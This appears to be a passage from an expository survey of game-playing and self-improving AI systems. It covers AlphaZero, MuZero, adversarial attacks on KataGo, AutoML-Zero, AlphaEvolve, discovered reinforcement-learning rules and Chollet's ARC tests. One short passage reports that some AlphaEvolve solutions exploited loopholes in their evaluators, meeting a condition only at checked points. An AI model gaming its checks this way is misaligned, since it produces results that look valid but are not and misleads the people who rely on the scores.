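| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | Won 61% |

The earlier paper *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 million training games for chess, 24 million for shogi and 21 million for a shorter run in Go. The training times are short because 5,000 specialized chips generated the games. One chip would have needed about five years for the chess games.

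Stockfish better represented the old way of building a game program. Strong players and programmers wrote its features, much as Samuel wrote his. It examined 60 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 60,000. AlphaZero also won from each of the most popular human openings, many of which it had found for itself during training. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

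The same training procedure worked for different games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, so the network that had learned chess could not play shogi.

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out which position would follow each move. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and others described in 2019, learned a substitute for them. One part of its network turned the current board into a set of numbers. A second part took those numbers and a possible move and predicted the numbers that would follow, along with any immediate reward. A third part gave move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. MuZero could then search ahead by applying the second part repeatedly.

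DeepMind trained the numbers MuZero uses to represent a position only to predict rewards, values and the search's choices, not to describe the board, so they could leave out anything that did not matter for play. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, did slightly better in Go, and also learned 57 Atari video games without being given their rules. In the board games it still received a list of the legal moves in the current position, and the software running each game enforced the rules and declared the winner.

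### How blank was the slate?

In its papers, DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats a mind's abilities as a function of its built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost none of the first three.

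He found that DeepMind's programmers had built a lot into all three systems, including the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board. They also chose a *convolutional* network, which applies the same weights at every place on the board, so it can recognize a pattern learned in one corner when it appears in another. For AlphaGo Zero, they added the symmetries of Go. Fan Hui, a former European Go champion, was one of the AlphaGo Zero paper's seventeen authors.

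DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaZero itself lists the knowledge supplied to the program, including the grid-shaped network, perfect knowledge of the rules, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length of games. Marcus and DeepMind therefore largely agree about what the programs contained, but disagree about whether a program with this knowledge can be called a "blank slate".

Marcus is right about the phrase, and he could have made the point without examining the programs, since every learner needs an inductive bias. His more interesting argument is that this machinery made the programs succeed. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari games had no rules, no tree search and no symmetries. Marcus assumed that it could not have mastered Go, and concluded that the extra structure accounted for part of the difference. He also suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and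 not published the failure, but he had no evidence for that.

The amount that search added to AlphaGo Zero's strength supports him. The program had a rating of 3,055 when its network simply played its most probable move, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. However, even without search, its rating was close to the 3,144 of the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which did use search. Training had stored much of what the search found in the network's weights.

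One reply to Marcus is that the built-in parts are general. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of the Go board, as AlphaGo Zero had, and still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The convolutional network suits chess less well than Go, because a queen can cross the board in one move and a pawn's legal moves depend on its position, yet the same design worked for both. For chess and shogi, Silver and colleagues also replaced the board-shaped output with a plain list of moves, and the final result was almost identical. A tree search with no knowledge of openings, piece values or strategy is more like a preference for short rules than a list of good moves.

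Another reply is that programs can learn some of the parts people once supplied. About two years after Marcus wrote, MuZero learned the rules it used in planning, though people still supplied its tree search. Researchers have also had machines discover learning rules, as the next section describes. Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, had gone further in a 2017 debate with Marcus. Marcus listed ten things he thought an intelligent system might need from the start, such as representations of objects and causes, and LeCun argued that none of them had to be innate.

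Neither reply addresses Marcus's comparison with people. He doubted that people are born with Monte Carlo tree search, and they are certainly not born knowing the rules of Go or the layout of its 19 × 19 board. In that respect AlphaZero began with more knowledge of its task than any child does. Marcus also thought that the lesson might not extend beyond games like these, in which two players take turns, both can see everything and luck has no role. Poker involves hidden cards and luck, and Diplomacy requires negotiation. He admitted that his argument that AI in general needs more built-in knowledge was weaker than his criticism of DeepMind's claims, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of knowledge help.

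### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A list of what people supplied doesn't show what AlphaZero learned. Its wins show that it learned something, but a strong program might win just by calculating faster than its opponents. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero had and people did not, then tried to teach them to people.

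When AlphaZero's network evaluates a position, each of its layers turns the position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that positions further along it show more of the concept. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero had chosen and lines that its search had considered and rejected. They then looked for the simplest direction v, the one with the smallest total size of its entries, for which

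v · (position on the chosen line) ≥ v · (matching position on a rejected line)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A direction found this way represents something that AlphaZero's plan increased and the alternatives did not.

Many such directions would be useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They kept a concept only if another program that didn't already know it could learn it from examples and choose suitable moves. They also compared AlphaZero's own games with human games and kept only the concepts that used information missing from the human games but present in AlphaZero's.

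Each surviving concept became a set of chess puzzles. In one puzzle, most players would capture a pawn with the rook on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to its own first row to regroup its pieces on the other side. Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and then attempted others. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. Their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves and did not merely copy them.

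With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from getting used to the kinds of moves AlphaZero plays. The test of novelty is also imperfect because it used AlphaZero's own internal numbers, and people may know an idea that those numbers do not pick out in human games. But the grandmasters missed many of the moves at first, which would be surprising if the ideas were common knowledge.

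The study is still some of the best evidence from these cases that a learning system acquired knowledge no person had supplied. DeepMind's programmers could not have built these concepts into AlphaZero, since some of the best players in the world had to learn them from it. Samuel's reply, that people had put in whatever follows from the rules they wrote, would apply to every good move AlphaZero played.

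### How much practice, and how much transfer

AlphaZero needed far more practice than a person. Someone who played ten serious games of chess every day for thirty years would play about 110,000 games, and most professionals play far fewer. AlphaZero played 44 million, about 400 times as many. Blondie24's evolution used only slightly more than 110,000 games, including those played by networks that were eliminated, but it produced a player well short of a master.

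A professional, however, also learns from coaches, books and the games of earlier masters. Silver and colleagues compare AlphaGo Zero with humankind, which built up its knowledge of Go from millions of games over thousands of years. By that comparison, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games no longer look excessive, though no single person had to play all the human games to benefit from them. Adding evolution to the count would mean calling it a form of learning, which Marcus rejects. He regards evolution as a way of building prior knowledge into an animal, and thinks the broader definition would make "learning" cover any change over time.

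People are better at adapting what they know. Marcus pointed out that someone who plays Go can also play on a smaller board, try to lose on purpose, or say whether a position is symmetrical. He argued from AlphaZero's design, without testing it, that it could do none of these without retraining or new code. The fixed board size, at least, was a design choice, because KataGo, a later Go program that learns by self-play in much the same way, trains one network on boards of many sizes. Even so, someone had to decide in advance to include those sizes in its training.

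### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo plays far better than any person, but people have found a way to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an *adversary*, a program trained to exploit the weaknesses of a particular opponent. Its best strategy uses a ring of stones.

A connected group of stones in Go survives as long as it has at least one *liberty*, an empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a closed ring, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board. The adversary could still beat KataGo when KataGo searched much more deeply, running ten million simulations per move.

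An amateur might fall for the trick once, but a trained network repeats the mistake because its weights stay fixed during play. Self-play may never have corrected the mistake, because when both sides overlook the same trick, neither uses it against the other. Networks that evolve by competing can also keep beating their latest rivals without improving overall. Chellapilla and Fogel had looked for this problem in checkers and saw no sign of it.

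KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. One was to train KataGo against an adversary, train a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeat. The other was to change the design of the network. The original design is a plausible cause of the weakness because a convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and may have trouble following a ring all the way round. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

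The defended programs had learned to avoid particular rings but not what the rings had in common. People were better at generalizing. A strong Go player who had helped build the original adversary learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs, including some that the adversary had never trained against. Defending against the attack should be even easier for a person, because a teacher can tell someone who has just lost a ring of stones to count its liberties, and the pupil can do that in the next game wherever the ring appears.

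## Evolutionary search for algorithms and learning rules

KataGo and AlphaZero taught themselves to play, but people wrote the procedures that adjusted their weights. Samuel had likewise remarked in 1967 that people were still doing the learning needed to improve his program's search. Researchers have since built systems that improve algorithms, and these systems acquire part of what people used to supply.

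### Evolving a learning program from nothing

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to evolve complete learning programs from simple mathematical operations. Each program has a small memory for numbers, vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers), and three parts called Setup, Predict and Learn. Setup runs once, at the start. For each training example, Predict then receives the example and produces an answer, and Learn receives the correct answer and can change anything in the memory. The program's score comes from new examples, on which only Predict runs.

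A simple learner, much like the spam filter, fits into this form in six instructions. Here v0 holds an example's features, v1 the weights and s0 the correct answer:

| Part | Instruction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | s3 = 0.1 | Sets the size of the corrections |
| Predict | s1 = v1 · v0 | Adds up the weighted features |
| Learn | s2 = s0 − s1 | Finds the error |
| Learn | s2 = s2 × s3 | Scales it down |
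| Learn | v2 = s2 × v0 | Works out a correction for each weight |
| Learn | v1 = v1 + v2 | Corrects the weights |

Real and colleagues allowed 65 operations, all typically learned by high school. They left out derivatives and every idea specific to machine learning. The search starts with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it deletes the oldest program, picks ten others at random, copies the best of the ten and usually mutates the copy. A mutation adds or removes an instruction, fills a whole part of the program with random instructions, or alters a detail such as a constant.

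Good programs are extremely rare in this search space. Even after Real and colleagues had fixed the length of each part of the program and removed unneeded operations, only about one random program in 10 million beat a standard hand-written learner at the easy task of fitting a weighted sum. Evolution succeeded five times as often as random search on this task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

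They then tried examples labelled by small neural networks with random weights. When they scored programs on a single network, the search produced a program that contained that network's weights as constants. When they used many networks with different weights, 100 for example, no single set of constants could match them all, and the search produced a program that learned the weights. The search had rediscovered *backpropagation*, the standard way of training neural networks, which works out how much each weight in an earlier layer contributed to the error. This is less remarkable because people had narrowed the search for this experiment, allowing only the operations that such a network needs and setting the length of each part of the program to match the known solution.

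The main experiment dropped those restrictions. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object in tiny photographs or, in half of the computer processes, two kinds of handwritten digit. Real and colleagues used 36 pairs of categories for the search and kept 9 others for choosing among the results. They ran 10,000 processes, and a typical run took five days. At the reported speeds, that comes to more than 8 trillion programs, although the system recognized many duplicates and did not retest them.

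In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program did better on the unseen pairs than a small hand-designed network. Real and colleagues retuned the constants in the best one, gave the hand-designed learners the same amount of computing for tuning, and compared them on full-sized pictures:

| Pictures | Best evolved program | Hand-designed two-layer network | Hand-designed weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs like those in the search | 84.1% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
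| House numbers | 88.1% | 85.1% | 59.6% |
| Shrunken photographs from ImageNet | 80.8% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| Clothing | 98.6% | 98.2% | 97.9% |

The learning method transferred to the last three collections, which the search never used. But a two-layer network was a weak baseline even in 2020, and the evolved programs could not use some techniques that the best systems relied on. The winning program combined several known ideas, such as adding noise to the pictures and scaling every correction to the same length.

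Real and colleagues also started the search from a working network and changed the tasks. Each change led to a different technique:

| Change to the tasks | Technique that evolved | Runs with the change | Runs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Random noise inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes through the data instead of 100 | Corrections that shrink as training goes on | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
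| Ten categories instead of two | Corrections whose size depends on the weights | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Human engineers use versions of the first two for the same reasons. Nobody knows why the third helps. The researchers had not given the search any information about them, and the comparison runs make luck an unlikely explanation.

People still decided that a learner consists of Setup, Predict and Learn, and that it sees one example at a time. Real and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes some known methods, including any that work on batches of examples. They also had to repair some evolved programs by hand before using them on new tasks. For example, a line might multiply two quantities only because the result happened to be a good step size for the original pictures.

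### A language model as the source of mutations

In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, which kept the evolving population but used a language model to write the new candidates. The model receives some of the better programs so far and writes another, which an automatic evaluator runs and scores. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which concerns how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this as the first use of a language model to help discover new, provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem.

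FunSearch evolved a single function of up to about 20 lines, and used millions of samples from a small model trained on code. Its successor AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines, and thousands of samples are enough. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user provides a function for scoring solutions and a starting program, which can be very crude, and may add background such as equations or research papers. The system then repeats these steps:

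1. It takes a parent program from its database, along with some other past programs for inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and the user's instructions.
3. The language model replies with passages to replace and new code to put in their place.
4. The system makes the changes and scores the result, usually on easy tests first so that bad programs fail cheaply.
5. It stores the new program and its score.

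One result is short enough to show in full. Google's data centres have to decide which machine should run each waiting job. If a job would take up a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the evolved rule gives that machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 if c and m are equal and to more if they are not. A machine with c and m both at 0.5 scores −3, while one with 0.8 and 0.2 scores −5.25. The rule therefore avoids machines on which the job would use up one resource and leave the other idle. Google measured an average saving of 0.7 per cent of its computing resources, and its engineers could read the rule before relying on it, which nobody could do with Thompson's circuit.

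### One multiplication fewer

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing in neural networks and computer graphics. Each entry of the answer combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. For two 2 × 2 matrices the ordinary method uses eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Suppose the first matrix, A, has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second, B, has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Writing a₁₂ for the entry of A in row 1 and column 2, his seven products are:

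| Product | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | a₁₁ × (b₁₂ − b₂₂) | −2 |
| p₂ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂) × b₂₂ | 24 |
| p₃ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂) × b₁₁ | 35 |
| p₄ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂) × (b₂₁ + b₂₂) | −30 |
| p₅ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂) × (b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 65 |
| p₆ | a₂₂ × (b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 8 |
| p₇ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁) × (b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 22 |

Adding and subtracting these values then gives the answer. The top row is p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆ = 19 and p₁ + p₂ = 22, and the bottom row is p₃ + p₆ = 43 and p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃ = 50.

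A 4 × 4 matrix can be divided into four 2 × 2 blocks. Multiplying two such matrices by using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the ordinary method. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. This method uses complex numbers, which include a square root of −1, but it also multiplies matrices of ordinary numbers exactly.

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor had already found a way to multiply 4x4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications work for ordinary numbers but not when the entries are themselves blocks, which rules out applying them repeatedly to larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues claim the first improvement in 56 years among methods without either restriction. This claim may be too strong, because Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025),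 in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note that somebody had announced a similar result earlier.

The practical gain is modest. Splitting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix into 4 × 4 blocks six times would save about 12 per cent of the multiplications (1 − (48/49)⁶). For single 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers, the new method takes more work because it needs many more additions. The version in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) uses 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, while the ordinary method uses 64 and 48. The paper does not report a measured gain in speed. Researchers already knew of methods that, in theory, need far fewer multiplications on enormous matrices.

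AlphaEvolve found the list of 48 products by evolving a program that searches for such lists. It started from a standard program that makes small numerical adjustments to a random guess. It scored each version on the fewest multiplications it reached for several sizes of matrix and on how often it reached that number. After 15 successful mutations, the program added random noise to its guesses, penalized very large numbers and pushed its numbers towards whole and half values. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known number of multiplications for 14 sizes of matrix, but only matched the existing 23 for 3 × 3.

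The push towards whole and half values was partly the researchers' idea, since they had asked for nearly whole numbers in the prompt and their evaluator rounded each number to the nearest whole or half. Dumas and colleagues then extended the result by finding a change of coordinates that removed the complex numbers and kept the count at 48.

### Does the evolution matter?

Novikov and colleagues tested whether a strong language model could find such improvements without an evolving population by giving it the same starting program every time, so that it could not build on earlier successes. Performance dropped substantially on both matrix multiplication and the *kissing number* problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. (In 11 dimensions the full system had raised the record from 592 to 593.) Performance also fell on both problems when they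 removed the background information from the prompt, and on matrix multiplication when they used only a small language model or let the system change only one part of the program.

They averaged three runs of each version and found that evolution adds a good deal to a language model. The results are weaker evidence of how much the language model adds to evolution, because no version replaced it with random mutations. Later experiments with cheaper models give a little more evidence on this. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many attempts as an expensive one but could still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. Runs that mixed cheap and expensive models sometimes did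 better than runs with only the best models, perhaps because the weaker model's odd suggestions added variety.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, extended the tests to 67 problems and published their failures too. In most cases AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer. It found better answers to several problems and failed to match the published result on others. Most problems took no more than a few hours to set up.

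Rediscoveries are hard to interpret. On one problem in four dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a construction almost the same as a published one, although nobody had given it the paper. The paper might have been in the language model's training data, so this could be discovery, memory or some of each. An improvement on the best published answer avoids this ambiguity, at least for the final object.

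In another experiment, a small hint greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results. The task was to make a *Nikodym set* as small as possible. This is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a q × q grid, with q the square of a prime, mathematicians knew how to leave out about q^1.5 points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that leaving out q^1.5 was possible, without saying how. It immediately found sets of roughly the right size and eventually matched the known result. A student who learns that a better answer exists also tends to look harder, but the score alone had not been enough for AlphaEvolve to find one.

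The scoring rule mattered as it had for Thompson. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, scoring the distances between them worked better than counting how many touched, because it rewarded near misses. Some of AlphaEvolve's solutions also exploited loopholes in the scoring, as the evolved designs for aircraft brakes had. For instance, if an evaluator checked a condition only at separate points, a solution could satisfy it at those points and break it in between.

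Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve was good at finding results already within reach, which people had missed because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so long. They thought it was probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. They were judging one system in late 2025. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* reached a similar view on matrix multiplication. It lowered the theoretical limit on how fast the work must grow with matrix size, to n^2.371177. This improvement was about as large as most of the steps people had made in the previous 40 years, but according to the paper, bigger ones will probably need new mathematics.

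Other groups can now run this kind of search without Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

### A machine-made rule for learning from rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns from rewards, as Turing wanted his child machine to do. People normally write the rule that turns rewards into changes in behaviour. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers had worked out these rules by hand over many years, and examines whether a machine could find alternatives to the basic ideas behind them. One of those basic ideas is to correct a prediction by comparing it with a later one, which Samuel's program did in the 1950s.

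In December 2025 a team led by Junhyuk Oh at Google DeepMind published a stronger rule in *Nature*. The rule is a neural network with its own weights, η, and training works on two levels:

w_new = w_old + U(η, experience)

η_new = η_old + b × (the direction in which η most increases later rewards)

The first line describes a game-playing program, or *agent*, learning a game by the current rule U. The second describes how the rule is improved, in small steps of size b, according to how well the agents that use it end up playing. McCoy and Griffiths used a similar two-level method to find good starting weights for learning grammar. In both methods, as in evolutionary search, the system acquires its learning procedure, but neither is evolution because neither needs a population or mutations.

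The team developed a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari video games. According to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, agents using Disco57 scored 13.86 on those games, more than agents using any earlier human-designed rule. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference player. This score does not measure how well the rule transfers to new tasks, because the team developed it on the same games.

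The team therefore tested Disco57, without further changes, on games that had not been used to discover it. These included ProcGen, which has computer-generated levels, and NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. According to Google DeepMind's *disco rl* page, the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods on a number of demanding benchmarks. This is good evidence that the rule is useful beyond Atari, though the claim is looser than the one about Atari itself. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered on a wider range of games and did better still. Those games included ProcGen, so Disco103's ProcGen results do not measure transfer.

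Disco57 transfers a way of learning to a new game but not skill, so an agent using it starts with no idea of what a door or an enemy is. Someone who had played 57 video games would already know these things, and would probably also have become a faster learner. It is unclear whether the method that produced Disco57 is the best way to find such rules, because *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had hardly compared the alternatives.

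### Does moving the human contribution up a level remove it?

In each of these systems, people wrote something that produced an algorithm, and the algorithm then produced the result:

| System | What people supplied | Algorithm it acquired | What that algorithm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | 65 operations, the three-part form, the pictures, the search | A learning program | Weights for each task |
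| AlphaEvolve on matrices | The evaluator, a starting program, a prompt, a language model | A search program | The 48 products |
| Disco57 | The two-level procedure, the network design, the Atari games | A learning rule | Weights for each game |

As Samuel argued against Wiener, somebody always has to write the rules for the top level. Adding levels cannot remove the human contribution.

Evolutionary search can change how much the programmer decides. The programmer of the spam filter decided how it would correct its mistakes. The AutoML-Zero team made a more general contribution and left that open. The same operations and search led to added noise when data were short and to shrinking corrections when time was short. They could also have produced a vast number of useless techniques, so it seems wrong to credit the team with choosing the one that worked.

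People supplied far more to AlphaEvolve than to AutoML-Zero, even though they wrote less of it for the task. AlphaEvolve's users wrote little about the solution, but its language model had learned from an enormous amount of human code and text, which certainly covered numerical search and very probably covered Strassen's method. Its changes included standard tools such as weight decay and added noise, whereas a classic genetic algorithm mutates at random. The techniques came largely from the literature, but the search produced the particular combination and the 48 products. One could say much the same of a mathematician, who learns standard techniques from other people and gets credit for using them to find something new.

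In the diagram in Novikov and colleagues' paper, people decide "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?" But people also supplied some of the how, such as the advice to look for nearly whole numbers. Georgiev and colleagues found that an expert in the subject always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than a non-expert did. Even saying what one wants can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system, reports that experts, whose work had moved from writing the algorithm to describing the problem, spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions.

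Developers continue to hand more of the search process over to models. In AlphaEvolve, a fixed procedure chooses the parents, and the model writes each change without being able to test it first. The University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents describes AVO, a system NVIDIA introduced in March 2026, in which a coding agent handles the whole step of producing a new candidate. AlphaEvolve has also helped to improve the training of Google's Gemini models, which generate its mutations. It sped up a routine used in that training by 23 per cent on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Here too, engineers chose the routine and set speed as the goal.

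The language model inside AlphaEvolve does not learn from the searches it is used in. AlphaEvolve can use what it found on earlier problems only if somebody puts it into the next run. Results improve when users put related problems into a single run, because a program that works for one problem can become the parent of a program for another. A mathematician, by contrast, would approach a new problem differently after working through 67 others, as Georgiev and colleagues did. They report that they got better at writing prompts the more they tried.

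## Learning an unfamiliar task: the ARC tests

AlphaEvolve's users define a problem and a way of scoring answers before the search begins. People can also learn tasks that nobody has prepared them for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed judging machines by how efficiently they do this. He argued that high skill at a known task shows little by itself, because developers can reach whatever level they like by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge.

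Developers can give a program skill at a task through built-in knowledge, such as chess strategy written into a chess program, or through data. A developer could store a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and have the program look up the stored situation most like the current one. More data would improve its play, but only in situations similar to those it had stored. Chollet's real example was OpenAI's program for the game *Dota 2*, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

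A person's skill at chess is good evidence of general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess and the person must have used that ability to learn it. Chollet pointed out that this inference fails for a machine that became skilled in some other way.

### The parts of Chollet's measure

Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over some range of tasks. Roughly, each task contributes

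skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the measure averages these contributions, giving more weight to tasks that the assessor values. By *priors* Chollet meant all the relevant knowledge a learner starts with, which is broader than the prior probabilities in Bayes's rule.

He defined everything except skill relative to the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the fraction of that program already contained in the learner's starting state. Experience is the relevant new information that practice provides, divided by that program's length. If a slow learner has to see the same lesson ten times, the lesson counts ten times, so experience can exceed 1. Generalization difficulty is the fraction of the shortest program still missing when the learner's starting state is combined with the simplest program that would have done perfectly during practice.

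Chollet illustrated the last idea with labelled points on a line. Suppose the practice examples are −0.75, labelled "no", and 0.15, labelled "yes". The rule "yes if above zero" fits both, but it fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right label is "yes". A longer program that stores both practice points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. When the simplest rule that fits the practice examples also works on the test, the generalization difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing.

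With invented numbers, three learners that all reach a skill of 1 compare like this:

| Learner | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.10 |
| Most of the solution built in | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The last learner needs the least practice and gets the lowest value, since there was hardly anything left for it to work out.

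Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet accepted that fully measuring a system's priors was impractical, and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors and listing those priors. He offered the definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only right one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, but grants that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

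### A puzzle with three examples

Chollet also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1), with 1,000 puzzles, most of them made by hand. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, and each pair has an input and an output. The solver must work out the rule and produce the output for a new input. Here is a small puzzle in the same style, with R for red, B for blue and a dot for an empty cell:

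| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R R · · · B | · · · R R B |
| Example 2 | · R · · B · | · · · R B · |
| Example 3 | B · · · R · | B R · · · · |
| Test | · B · · R R | ? |

The rule "move red to the right until it touches blue" fits the first two examples but not the third, where red moves left. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits all three, so the answer is · B R R · ·. To find it, the solver has to see two neighbouring red cells as one object that keeps its shape and cannot pass through another object.

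A solver has almost no chance of guessing the right answer. Even in this example, ten colours in six cells give a million possible outputs, and grids in the actual tests can be as large as 30 × 30. Chollet allowed three attempts, but the solver had to choose the grid's size and get every cell right.

He tried to limit the knowledge that the puzzles require to what developmental psychologists call *core knowledge*, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. He listed knowledge of objects and contact, goals, small numbers, and simple geometry such as symmetry and "inside". The puzzles use no words or pictures of familiar things. He admitted that exactly what knowledge is innate is an open problem. He also tested the puzzles on only three people, all with high IQs, and every puzzle was solved by at least one of them.

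### Searching for programs

Chollet thought that existing machine learning could not make meaningful progress on ARC, and suggested program search instead. Programmers would write a small language of operations, such as moving or counting objects. The system would generate programs in that language and keep the ones that turned every example input into the right output. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, did this by brute force and solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles.

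Evolutionary search can replace the brute force. A language model writes and revises the programs, as in AlphaEvolve, and the search tests them on the puzzle's examples. In 2025 Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer built SOAR, which also trained its language model on programs from its own searches. Even failed programs served as training data, because each one correctly solved a different puzzle, the one whose outputs it had produced. SOAR solved 52 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Jeremy Berman also used evolutionary search, first on Python programs and later on plain-English instructions, which a language model then followed.

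The scoring rule in these searches only compares grids, so it provides little information about the solution. It is also an incomplete test, because many programs reproduce three examples but fail on the fourth input, as "move red to the right" would if the third example were missing. The choice among the programs that reproduce the examples depends on the search's inductive bias, which in these systems comes mostly from a language model trained on human code.

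### CompressARC, which learns from one puzzle at a time

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, does without a pretrained model and without training puzzles. Its neural network starts with random weights and learns only from the puzzle in front of it, which may have as few as two examples. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) explains that the method looks for a short description of the puzzle, on the principle that a description can be short only if it captures the pattern. The quantity it reduces is roughly

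total length = length of the description + length of the corrections

The description is what the network needs in order to draw this puzzle, and the corrections are whatever it takes to turn the network's drawing into the grids actually shown. The missing answer adds nothing to the total, so the network fills it in with whatever its short description implies. (Choosing the shortest total is close to choosing the most probable hypothesis by Bayes's rule, with length in place of improbability.)

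*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) describes an earlier program that used grid models people had designed by hand. For one puzzle, a longer model left much less to specify separately. A model that captured no pattern had a length of 18 and left 12,359 to specify. The model that solved the puzzle had a length of 127 and left 1,711, all of it for the input grids, because the model and the inputs determined the output grids.

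CompressARC has about 76,000 adjustable numbers and solves 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Chollet had not expected the simplest program that fits the examples to generalize well. A score of 20 per cent is far below human performance, but it is high for a system trained only on these puzzles.

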